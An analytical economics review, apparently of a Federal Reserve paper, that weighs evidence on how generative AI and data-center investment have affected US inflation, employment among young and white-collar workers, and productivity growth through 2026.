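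The weight of the whole category is also doubtful. Software and accessories make up 1.2 percent of core PCE but 0.035 percent of the core CPI. The CPI weights come from a survey in which the average household reported spending about $35 in 2024 on software, apps and portable memory combined. BEA starts from businesses' reported sales to individuals, which came to about $95 billion in 2017, or roughly $750 per household. The survey probably understates spending because people forget small purchases, while BEA's figure may overstate it by including software that individuals buy for work. At the CPI's weight, a 14.5 percent price increase would add about 0.005 percentage point to core CPI inflation.

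The same shortage therefore has a much smaller measured effect abroad. 华尔街见闻's *AI加剧美国通胀？* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs estimates that categories closely tied to memory prices would add about 0.36 percentage point to core inflation in the United States at their peak, but an average of 0.05 point in other advanced economies.

Improvements in software can also cause the price index to overstate inflation. Suppose a photo-editing subscription rises from $100 to $120 and gains an AI tool. If the tool is worth $15 to customers, only $5 of the increase is inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no explicit adjustment of this kind for software, so the full $20 counts. In the past, stores usually discounted the old version of a program when a new one came out, and the index recorded the discount as a fall in price. Software sold by subscription often has no old version to discount.

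AI features can also make it hard to separate higher prices from greater use. If a company charges a fixed monthly fee and its customers send twice as many requests to the AI, the company's computing bill rises, and it may raise the fee to cover it. The index treats the higher fee as a price increase, although customers are also using more of the service.

Barbarino and colleagues recalculated software's contribution to core inflation under different assumptions to see how much these problems might matter. For the quality assumption, they compared the AI models available in November 2025 with those available in March 2026 on 117 test results and found an average improvement of 39 percent.

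| Assumption | Annualized rise in software prices, November 2025 to March 2026 | Contribution to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 73.1 percent | 0.66 point |
| Remove flash drives and discs | 52.0 percent | 0.50 point |
| Also count a quarter of the AI improvement as better software | 22.0 percent | 0.24 point |
| Count half of the AI improvement instead | 1.1 percent | 0.01 point |
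| Software prices kept to their long-term trend | −5.3 percent | −0.07 point |

The flash drive correction is much better justified than the quality corrections. A model that scores 39 percent higher on mathematics and coding tests is not worth 39 percent more to someone keeping a household budget. The consumer software category also includes games and other programs that may contain no generative AI. Counting even a quarter of the improvement implies that all consumer software became almost 10 percent better in four months. The economists regard the test results as an upper limit on the gain in quality.

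Producer prices suggest that a good part of the increase in consumer software prices was real. According to O'Trakoun, publishers of application software charged 8.5 percent more in May 2026 than a year earlier, which was also a record increase. If consumer software prices rose at that rate, they added about 0.09 percentage point to headline inflation instead of 0.15. The comparison is rough because the producer index also covers software for businesses.

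It is less clear that AI features caused that increase. Microsoft gave its AI assistant, Copilot, as the reason for raising the price of its consumer Microsoft 365 subscription in January 2025, the first increase since the subscription began in 2013. But that was too early to explain price rises in the year to March 2026. Publishers may also be passing on the cost of running their software in data centers, but prices for hosting and related services have risen by only about 1.9 percent a year since the pandemic, so they can explain little of the 8.5 percent increase.

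BEA has since changed its method and now combines the CPI for software with producer prices for game publishing, hosting and similar services (BEA 2026). Horwich reports that the change removes storage media and applies to the past five years of data. The paper's March figures and the 14.5 percent figure for May predate the revision.

### Tariffs and the war in Iran

Tariffs raised the cost of many imports in 2025, including some electronics, but their timing does not match the price increases well. Barbarino and colleagues found little or no increase in flash drive prices in the year before November 2025, although the new tariffs had taken effect months earlier. Waugh found a low effective tariff on AI-related goods, which also cannot explain a 70 percent price increase. But tariffs may well help explain why electronics prices fell so little in 2025.

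The war in Iran began on February 28, 2026, so it can hardly have affected the paper's price data, which end in March. Core inflation had already risen before the war, from a three-month annualized rate of 2.4 percent in November to 4.1 percent in February, according to the investment firm PIMCO. The war matters more for later months. Core inflation excludes gasoline, but expensive fuel raises the cost of making and moving other goods, and those increases are hard to separate from the effects of AI.

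### Categories with high exposure to data centers

Comparing many categories at once might help separate AI from other causes. 金融界 reports that since January 2025, inflation in the core PCE categories most exposed to data centers has been about 5 percentage points higher than in categories with median exposure. It attributes the finding to related research but does not name the study or explain how exposure was measured.

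The 5-point gap's value as evidence depends on how exposure was measured. One method is to use the share of a product's costs that goes to chips, copper, electricity and other things that data centers buy. Laptops would then rank high and haircuts low, regardless of how their prices had changed. Another method is to check which prices rose along with data center spending. High exposure would then partly mean rising prices by definition, so the gap would be weak evidence that AI raised prices.

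Even if exposure is measured well, the gap is not an estimate of AI's effect on inflation. If the most exposed categories make up 3 percent of core spending, an extra 5 percentage points of inflation in each would add 0.15 point to core inflation. The gap also leaves out price increases common to all categories, such as those caused by higher electricity bills for stores and restaurants. It may also include the effect of tariffs, because the comparison starts just before they rose and imported electronics probably rank high on exposure.

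Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, measures exposure differently, by how much of an industry's work involves analysis, information processing and reasoning. After late 2022, producer prices rose about three-quarters to one percentage point a year faster in the more exposed industries. Abo-Zaid also estimates that AI added an average of nearly 0.2 point to annual inflation between 2007 and 2025. This estimate is weak evidence about the current boom, because most of that period came before generative AI and a different measure of AI activity raises the estimate to almost a full point.

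### Electricity

Data centers raise electricity prices in two ways. Power companies have to run costlier plants to meet the extra demand, and existing customers may have to help pay for new lines and equipment. Kay, Kilian and Taylor modeled mainly the first effect in *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, written for the Dallas Fed. They estimate that data centers will add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage point to annual headline inflation in 2030.

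Their model divides the country into 22 grid regions and calculates, hour by hour, the cheapest way to meet demand with the available power plants, including those that companies plan to build or retire. Adding the data centers' demand shows how much wholesale prices rise. Wholesale power accounts for about half of what households pay for electricity, and electricity makes up 1.27 percent of consumer spending, so approximately:

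addition to inflation = 1.27 percent × 0.5 × rise in wholesale price

A 20 percent rise in wholesale prices would therefore add about 0.13 point.

The result depends mainly on how many data centers companies build and connect to the grid. The upper figure of 0.13 point assumes that 60 percent of the proposed capacity connects and uses most of its power during business hours. The lower figure assumes that only 30 percent connects. Inflation in 2030 would be 1.02 points higher if all of it connected and ran at full power around the clock, a scenario Kay and colleagues consider highly implausible. They think the most likely outcome is between the low and middle scenarios. A shortfall in new wind and solar power could add as much as 0.10 point more.

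These estimates cover only households' electricity bills, which core inflation excludes. Businesses also pass some of their electricity costs on to customers. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that higher electricity prices would add 0.1 point to core inflation in both 2026 and 2027, with medical and food services contributing most. By July, the bank estimated that data centers' demand for power was already adding about 0.08 point, according to 华尔街见闻.

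### Higher productivity and higher demand

AI could also lower prices. If wages rise 4 percent and output per hour rises 1.5 percent, labor costs per unit of output rise about 2.5 percent. If AI raises growth in output per hour to 2.5 percent and wages still rise 4 percent, labor costs per unit rise only about 1.5 percent, and competition pushes firms to pass some of the saving on to customers.

According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues accept this possibility but see no sign of it in the data so far. Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, yet Horwich finds that software prices, which had fallen for decades, have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared. In Europe, however, researchers found lower inflation in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. AI may also help companies set prices more precisely and charge each customer more, which would offset some of the savings.

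The expectation of higher productivity can push prices up before productivity rises. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) examines this with a standard model of the US economy, in which households and firms learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. Households start spending some of their future income, and firms invest to prepare. The economy cannot yet produce more, so the extra demand raises inflation.

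If the gains arrive, output catches up with demand and inflation falls back toward 2 percent. If they do not, households and firms cut spending sharply, but inflation stays high for some time because the economy's capacity never grew. In a version where the central bank keeps interest rates constant, inflation rises further and stays above target even when the gains arrive.

The model shows how optimism could cause inflation, but not how much it has. Two Minneapolis Fed economists Horwich interviewed doubt that many households plan this way, since few people connect a richer future economy with their own income. They think rising share prices have affected spending more. If so, the boom raises demand even if households have no opinion about AI.

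Extra demand of this kind would raise a wide range of prices, including those unrelated to chips. Through May 2026, the increases looked fairly narrow. Core PCE inflation was 3.4 percent that month by the figures then available, according to the Associated Press. The research group Employ America (2026) put the inflation rate of the median category at 2.83 percent, and the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean, which leaves out the largest and smallest price changes, at 2.35 percent. Very large increases in a few categories were therefore raising the core figure. However, Employ America thinks the median and trimmed mean understate the underlying rate.

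### Inflation in late 2026

Inflation has since risen. Annual PCE inflation was 3.8 percent in October 2026, up from 3.6 percent in September, and core inflation rose from 3.1 to 3.3 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee said in November that AI investment was contributing to higher prices for services as well, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026).

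October's 3.3 percent can be a three-year high only if BEA has since lowered its May figure, originally 3.4 percent. The new software index probably explains some of that revision, because removing flash drives would lower measured inflation in the spring. BEA changed other price indexes in the same update, including the one for legal services, so software may not explain all of it.

The revision also makes the most widely quoted forecast harder to check. In July, Goldman Sachs estimated that memory, software and electricity were adding more than 0.2 percentage point to core inflation and would add 0.5 point by the end of the year. The bank expected about 0.36 point of that to come from the software and accessories index, which it predicted would be rising about 30 percent a year by November, largely because of memory prices. Because the index no longer includes storage media, the official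 figures may never show an increase that large, even if flash drives cost as much as the bank predicted. Even the full 0.5 point would account for well under half of the 1.3 points by which core inflation exceeded 2 percent in October.

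## Whether AI has reduced employment

Young people in occupations such as programming and customer service have fared worse in the job market since late 2022, and AI may well be part of the reason. But economists have found no clear effect on total US employment. Carollo and colleagues likewise describe the effects on the labor market as "small and somewhat mixed". They see some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come.

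### Exposure, use, hiring and layoffs

AI exposure measures how much of the work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. An insurance office may be highly exposed because AI could draft most of its letters, even if its employees write them all themselves.

AI can also shrink a workforce without any layoffs:

change in employment = people hired − people who quit or retire − people laid off

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and 15 leave each year by choice. If it hires only 10 replacements, employment falls to 95, though the firm has dismissed nobody. The five people it would otherwise have hired do not appear in any count of layoffs, and they may not appear in the unemployment rate either. A graduate who cannot find a programming job may work in a store, return to college or stop looking, and the official rate counts as unemployed only people who have no job and are looking for one.

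### The payroll study of young workers

According to 金融界, the paper cites a 16 percent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. The figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who have since revised the study.

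Their data come from ADP, the largest US payroll company, which handles pay for firms that together employ more than 25 million workers. They kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that companies switching payroll providers would not affect the numbers. They left out part-time workers and anyone without a recorded job title. That left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey covers only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

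For AI exposure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used scores that Tyna Eloundou and three coauthors published in 2024. Eloundou's team split each occupation into tasks and judged, with the help of the AI model GPT-4, whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half. The score is:

exposure = share of tasks exposed to a language model alone + ½ × share exposed only with additional software

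An occupation scores 0.5 if a model alone could halve the time needed for 30 percent of its tasks and, with additional software, could do the same for another 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by score and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives rank high, and nursing aides rank low.

They then compared the groups within the same firm and month, separately for each age group. In simplified form:

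log(employment) = firm's usual level for the group + firm's shock that month + exposure gap that month

Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in the most exposed occupations and 100 in the least exposed. After a bad year, it has 76 and 90, respectively. The decline from 100 to 90 counts as the effect of the firm's general trouble. The exposure gap is the remaining difference, about 16 percent, between 90 and 76. This control removes any shock that hits all of a firm's young workers equally, but not one that leads the firm to cut programmers more than warehouse staff.

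The estimated relative fall was 13 percent in the first version, which used data to July 2025. Silicon Canals reports that the version with the 16 percent estimate extends the data to September 2025. The estimated gaps for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude model, which separate tasks that users hand over completely from tasks they work on with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but grew where they mostly collaborate. This is consistent with AI replacing some novices' work, although people may use Claude differently from other models.

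A revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), appeared in August 2026, two months after Carollo and colleagues had finished most of their analysis. It reports a larger gap, but uses a different calculation.

| Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | Groups compared | Data up to | Adjusted for shocks to each firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | Most exposed fifth of occupations and least exposed fifth | July 2025 | Yes |
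| 16 percent | Most exposed fifth and least exposed fifth | September 2025 | Yes |
| 15 percent | Two most exposed fifths and the other three | July 2025 | No |
| 19 percent | Two most exposed fifths and the other three | June 2026 | No |

The gap therefore widened by 4 percentage points in about a year, from 15 to 19 percent, rather than by 3 points from 16. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction but now depend more on the details of the method. The paper's 16 percent is one of these adjusted estimates, so it is less reliable than it looked in June. The unadjusted gap is easier to reproduce but is weaker evidence about the cause.

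### From a relative fall to a number of jobs

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations therefore fell by 19 percent relative to the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of that gap is an actual decline in employment, and the rest comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

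Workers can also move between the groups being compared. Suppose 100 graduates would normally split evenly between exposed and less exposed occupations, but weak hiring in exposed occupations pushes four of them into less exposed ones. Exposed occupations then employ 46 graduates and less exposed occupations employ 54. Employment in exposed occupations has fallen about 15 percent relative to the less exposed group, although all 100 graduates have jobs.

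A rough calculation shows how much total employment could have fallen if none of the missing young workers had found other work. In the payroll sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment, and the most exposed fifth of occupations made up 38.3 percent. If young people were spread across occupations like everyone else, the paper's figure implies:

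7.4% × 38.3% × 16% ≈ 0.45% of total employment

The United States has about 160 million jobs, so this is roughly 700,000 jobs. The wider 19 percent gap covers two-fifths of occupations, which employ 66 percent of the sample. Using that gap, the estimate is about 0.9 percent of jobs, or 1.5 million.

The effect of AI on these workers is probably much smaller. Many of them have probably found other jobs, AI may explain only part of the gap, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the calculation leaves out everyone over 25 and any effect common to all occupations, such as the jobs that data center construction creates. Even a loss of 700,000 jobs, spread over about three years, would be hard to see in national employment figures.

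The comparison for workers of all ages is consistent with a small overall effect. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment in the payroll sample grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed from the release of ChatGPT to April 2026, a cumulative gap of about 3 percent.

### Programmers

Among narrow occupations, programming provides the clearest evidence of an effect on employment. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. This is consistent with Crane and Soto's finding of a broader slowdown in coder employment growth.

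The paper finds that weak industries do not explain the slowdown in coder employment growth. If an industry shrinks by 3 percent and coders keep the same share of its jobs, coder employment there falls by 3 percent whether or not anyone uses AI. Growth in coder employment slowed by more than industry weakness would explain, so employers seem to have wanted fewer coders for a given amount of business. AI is an obvious possible cause. Firms may also have hired too many coders during the pandemic, which an industry comparison cannot rule out.

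### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for an effect of AI on employment in the government's household survey. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, it compared employment changes across occupations with different AI exposure and found little relationship between the two. In a 2026 follow-up, Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn accounted for other differences between more and less exposed occupations and found no relationship.

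This is good evidence against a large effect on total employment, but weak evidence against an effect on novices. If the household survey has the same mix of workers as the ADP sample, only about 1,300 of its respondents each month are aged 22 to 25 and work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Chance could change a count that small by about 5 percent in either direction.

Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark is a more direct challenge, because it looks at employers that promote AI. They used administrative records and a difference-in-differences design:

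estimated effect = change at firms that encourage AI use − change at other firms

One way to estimate AI's effect on young workers' employment is to compare firms that encourage AI use with firms that don't. If young employment falls by 8 percent at the first group and by 7 percent at the second, the estimated effect is a fall of 1 percentage point. This method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind in Denmark, as in the United States, but that this was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they concluded AI adoption was not the main cause of the Danish decline.

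The Danish result weakens the case that AI explains the American pattern, but it is not conclusive. Employees often use AI without encouragement, which would narrow the difference in AI use between the two kinds of firm. By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job postings and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed.

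In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure by actual use instead of by what AI could do. They followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and compared those that feature heavily in Claude conversations with the rest, before and after 2023. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the heavy-use occupations. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

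Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with a clear gap in young people's employment and little difference in base pay. Some of the disagreement may arise because Edlich and Slok combined all ages, which could hide a fall in employment among novices. The disagreement over pay is harder to explain and is a good reason not to treat either result as established.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and earlier trends

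ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. Technology companies often rely on investors to pay for growth that will bring in money only years later, and high rates make such investments less attractive. These companies also employ many people in occupations exposed to AI. Higher interest rates could therefore have produced much the same employment pattern as AI.

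Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for exposure to rate increases and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening through mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though they may have started it.

Timing is evidence against another explanation, that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting for it since. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers. They have since fallen below that level, which a return to normal would not explain.

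The hardest objection to answer is that the employment problems attributed to AI began before AI could have caused them. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites research showing that recent graduates' unemployment was already rising before workplaces had language models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that some of the divergence in their data predates generative AI. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that hiring of young people in AI-exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of these trends may have begun earlier.

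An earlier trend leaves less of the gap to attribute to AI, although AI could still have had an effect later. If the gap was already widening by 1 percentage point a year, for example, the old trend would account for about 3.6 of the 19 points by June 2026. Hiring also began to fall immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Few firms used generative AI in those first months, so the drop probably had another cause, at least at first.

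Education and remote work may also explain some of the gap. It shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weak market for graduates in general. The gap remains when they control for remote work, but Lambert and Schindler find that remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Many of the jobs that AI could affect can also be done from home, and a firm may avoid hiring novices if nobody is in the office to train them.

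Reviews of this research disagree about how much it shows. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, concludes that AI may be partly responsible for the difficult job market facing new graduates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* considers claims of harm to particular groups premature. Several data sets provide strong evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but the evidence that AI is the cause is much weaker. Carollo and colleagues' statement that there is evidence of "some effect" is defensible if readers do not attribute the full 16 percent to AI.

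### Why novices may be hit first

Much of what new graduates bring to a job comes from textbooks and courses, the same kind of written material that language models learn from. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer will complain or why last year's software change failed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend heavily on written, standardized knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend more on practice. 金融界 reports that Carollo and colleagues give a similar explanation, adding that novices do more of the simple, standardized tasks.

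Firms also adjust in a way that hurts novices. Dismissing an employee costs money, lowers morale, and deprives the firm of what that person knows. Leaving a vacancy open costs much less. A firm unsure how much AI will change its work can therefore delay hiring, and the people it does not hire are mostly at the start of their careers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring of young workers, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

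There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, notes that AI assistants usually raise the productivity of the least experienced workers most. If an assistant lets a novice do the work of someone with two years' experience, novices become better value and firms might hire more of them. But if it also lets one experienced worker do the novice's tasks, the firm may not need the novice. Experiments that give AI to existing employees cannot show which option a firm will choose.

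Experience may protect some workers less than others. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among occupations with few college graduates, employment trends diverged between those more and less exposed to AI for workers up to age 40.

### Retraining and layoffs

A New York Fed survey suggests that firms have mostly kept the workers whose jobs AI affects. According to 金融界, firms reported retraining these workers more often than laying them off. Barr says that some firms that used AI reported limited layoffs or plans to hire less, while a much larger share planned to retrain their existing staff.

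The survey counts firms, so it is a poor guide to how many workers are affected. If 30 firms each retrain 10 people and one firm lays off 500, firms that retrain outnumber firms that lay people off by 30 to one, but 500 people lose their jobs and only 300 get training. Retraining also doesn't help people the firm never hired. A firm can retrain its existing staff and still stop recruiting graduates, so the survey result is consistent with the payroll study.

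*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of executives, reports that the gains from AI appear to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This may be why firms have not cut more jobs, since a firm that uses AI to develop and sell more products may need as many people as before.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

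A much larger estimate made the news eleven days after the Federal Reserve paper came out. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, describes RAISE US as a bipartisan nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI. The nonprofit's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

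Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with the 33.4 million it would have reached on its earlier path. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but are not being hired in the first place. They caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may also have contributed.

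The 1.5 million shortfall is the difference between actual employment and an extended trend line, so it depends on the trend chosen. If the trend since the end of 2019 had been 0.2 percentage point a year slower, the shortfall would be about 1 million. Barr pointed out in February that the labor force had hardly grown over the previous year, which is a reason to expect a slower trend. If white-collar employment had grown as fast as other employment since April 2023, there would be about 1.9 million more white-collar jobs. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from that of other causes.

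The timing is also evidence against attributing the whole shortfall to AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put the peak of white-collar employment in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but in later data the peak is in April 2023. Either way, the decline began when very few firms used AI to produce goods or services.

The report therefore does not contradict Carollo and colleagues, whose conclusion is about how much AI has changed employment. The 1.5 million is the combined effect of everything that has held back white-collar employment, including AI. It covers workers of all ages and appears to count whole industries, because the figures match the institute's definition of the white-collar core as finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. It would therefore include a janitor employed by a bank but not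 an accountant at a hospital. The payroll calculation for young workers also came to 1.5 million, by coincidence. The two groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

The report raises the upper limit on AI's possible effect on employment. If AI had caused the entire shortfall, it would have reduced total employment by about 0.9 percent, which is modest, but white-collar employment by 4.5 percent, which is not small. If it caused a quarter, the white-collar loss would be about 1.1 percent. The report's evidence on job postings is consistent with AI having caused part of the shortfall. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it barely changed. If entry-level jobs normally make up 20 percent of postings, their share would have fallen to between 18.4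 and 19.4 percent.

### Barr's three scenarios

In the February speech, Barr described three ways AI could affect the labor market. If firms adopt it gradually, some occupations shrink and others appear, unemployment may rise somewhat for a time, and many workers retrain successfully. If AI improves and spreads extremely fast, there is a "jobless boom" in which output soars, layoffs cause widespread unemployment, and many people eventually leave the labor force. If progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or money, AI becomes an everyday tool like email. The main danger is then to the financial system rather than to jobs, because investors have paid for more data centers than are needed.

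Barr judged that the evidence fitted gradual adoption best, without ruling out the more extreme outcomes. Later evidence also fits gradual adoption best. The gap for young workers has grown and white-collar employment has continued to fall, but mainly because firms have hired less, whereas the jobless boom scenario would bring mass layoffs. AI has not stalled either, since models have improved quickly and more firms use them.

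Slow change can still do lasting harm. Barr cites research showing that workers who start their careers in a weak job market can earn less for years. Weak hiring can also reduce employment quickly without layoffs. If 15 percent of an occupation's workers leave in a year and employers replace only a third of them, employment falls by 10 percent.

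## Whether AI has raised productivity

American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the decade before, and AI has probably contributed, but nobody has measured its share reliably. Carollo and colleagues think the share is small so far and that the pickup comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI. Data released since they finished their analysis in June do not overturn that view, but they are also consistent with AI explaining a fair part of the recent acceleration.

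### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when workers get more equipment, when they become more skilled, and when firms find better ways to use both. Total factor productivity (TFP) covers only the better ways. Economists call the calculation that separates them growth accounting:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + contribution of worker skills + growth in TFP

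Suppose output per hour grows by 2.5 percent. If capital's share of income is 40 percent and capital per hour grows by 3 percent, the added capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that growth. If a more skilled workforce adds 0.2 point, the remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth.

AI can affect two terms in this formula. A new data center holds billions of dollars of equipment and employs few people, so it raises capital per hour. An accountant who finishes more tax returns per hour with AI raises TFP, if the gain exceeds the cost of computing.

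TFP also rises temporarily when firms work their staff and machines harder, as when a restaurant serves a sudden crowd with the same cooks and ovens. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a second version of its *Total Factor Productivity* series that removes an estimate of this effect, called utilization. The adjustment is rough. An early release of the 2023 figures put adjusted TFP growth at an annualized −1.6 percent in the second quarter and 5.0 percent in the fourth. Such swings would hide an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, so only averages over several years are of much use.

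### The paper's argument

The reasoning of Carollo and colleagues comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years.
2. Most of the pickup began before generative AI spread.
3. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.
4. So AI has added little to productivity growth so far.

The conclusion is reasonable but doesn't strictly follow. The original causes of the pickup may have faded while AI took their place. If workers settling into new jobs added 1 percentage point to growth in 2023 and 0.3 point in 2026, while AI's contribution rose from zero to 0.7 point, total growth would look steady. A few very heavy users of AI could also produce a large gain even if most firms didn't use it.

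### How much growth has picked up

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, shows that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.3 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The rate was 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and has averaged 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore returned to its postwar average after an unusually weak period.

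The third quarter looks strong by itself. Output per hour grew at an annualized 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, because output rose by 4.9 percent while hours did not change. The bureau had first estimated 3.6 percent. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, links the change to an earlier upward revision to GDP growth.

But productivity growth varies from quarter to quarter. It was 2.1 percent in the second quarter. In a May speech, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) gave rates of 1.6 percent for the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4 percent.

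Even annual rates change after publication. The bureau's first estimate of growth for the year to the third quarter was 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, 2026). For the year to the end of 2025, Furman used a figure of 2.8 percent in March, but *Q1 2026: U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (Fleming, 2026) gives 2.5 percent. A revision of 0.3 percentage point is about as large as many estimates of AI's entire annual contribution.

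It is also uncertain whether the pickup will last. Musalem's staff assumed that productivity growth alternates between fast and slow periods, and estimated a 25 percent chance that the economy was in a fast one in early 2026. The stronger quarters since then have probably raised those odds.

### When the pickup began

Furman's estimates narrowly support the premise that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI. Furman calculated in March that productivity had grown by 2.2 percent a year over the six years to the end of 2025 and by 2.5 percent a year over the last two, which implies about 2.05 percent a year from 2020 to 2023. Growth therefore rose from the earlier 1.5 percent by about 0.55 percentage point before 2024 and by another 0.45 point afterward.

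The result changes when different periods are compared. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports that output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022 and by 2.5 percent a year from then to mid-2026. Dividing the data there places the whole acceleration after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The release of ChatGPT is a poor starting point for measuring generative AI's economic effects, however. In September 2023, fewer than 4 percent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. Yet by the San Francisco Fed's early figures, labor productivity was already growing at annualized rates of 2.3 to 3.3 percent in each of the last three quarters of that year, so something other than generative AI must have restarted productivity growth.

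Economists have offered several explanations for the rise in productivity. Musalem credits years of investment in automation, which firms made because labor and other costs were rising quickly. The San Francisco Fed also points to investment, and to fuller use of workers and equipment. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026) that many people found better jobs after the pandemic and have since stayed long enough to become good at them. That would raise productivity for only a few years, because learning slows as people gain experience in a job.

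### Total factor productivity since ChatGPT

If AI had made workers much more efficient across the economy, total factor productivity (TFP) should have grown faster, but it has not. The St. Louis Fed reports that utilization-adjusted TFP grew by an average of 1.11 percent a year after ChatGPT's debut, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent. In the four quarters to the end of 2025, it grew by 0.32 percent.

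Over those four quarters, labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Roughly 2.2 points of that must have come from more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, and firms working their people and machines harder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate annual measure of TFP growth also slowed, from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, as reported in Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026). AI use was spreading quickly at the time, so a large effect should have raised TFP growth.

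This is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the extra capital is in AI data centers, so AI may be raising labor productivity without raising TFP. Second, official statistics miss much of what firms spend on reorganizing around a new technology, which makes TFP look too low while they reorganize. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a research review that the economist Imas keeps updating, cites an estimate that counting such hidden investment for software and computer hardware would raise the level of TFP by 15.9 percent. That estimate covers earlier computing, so it shows how large the error can be but doesn't measure the error for AI.

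### From single tasks to the whole economy

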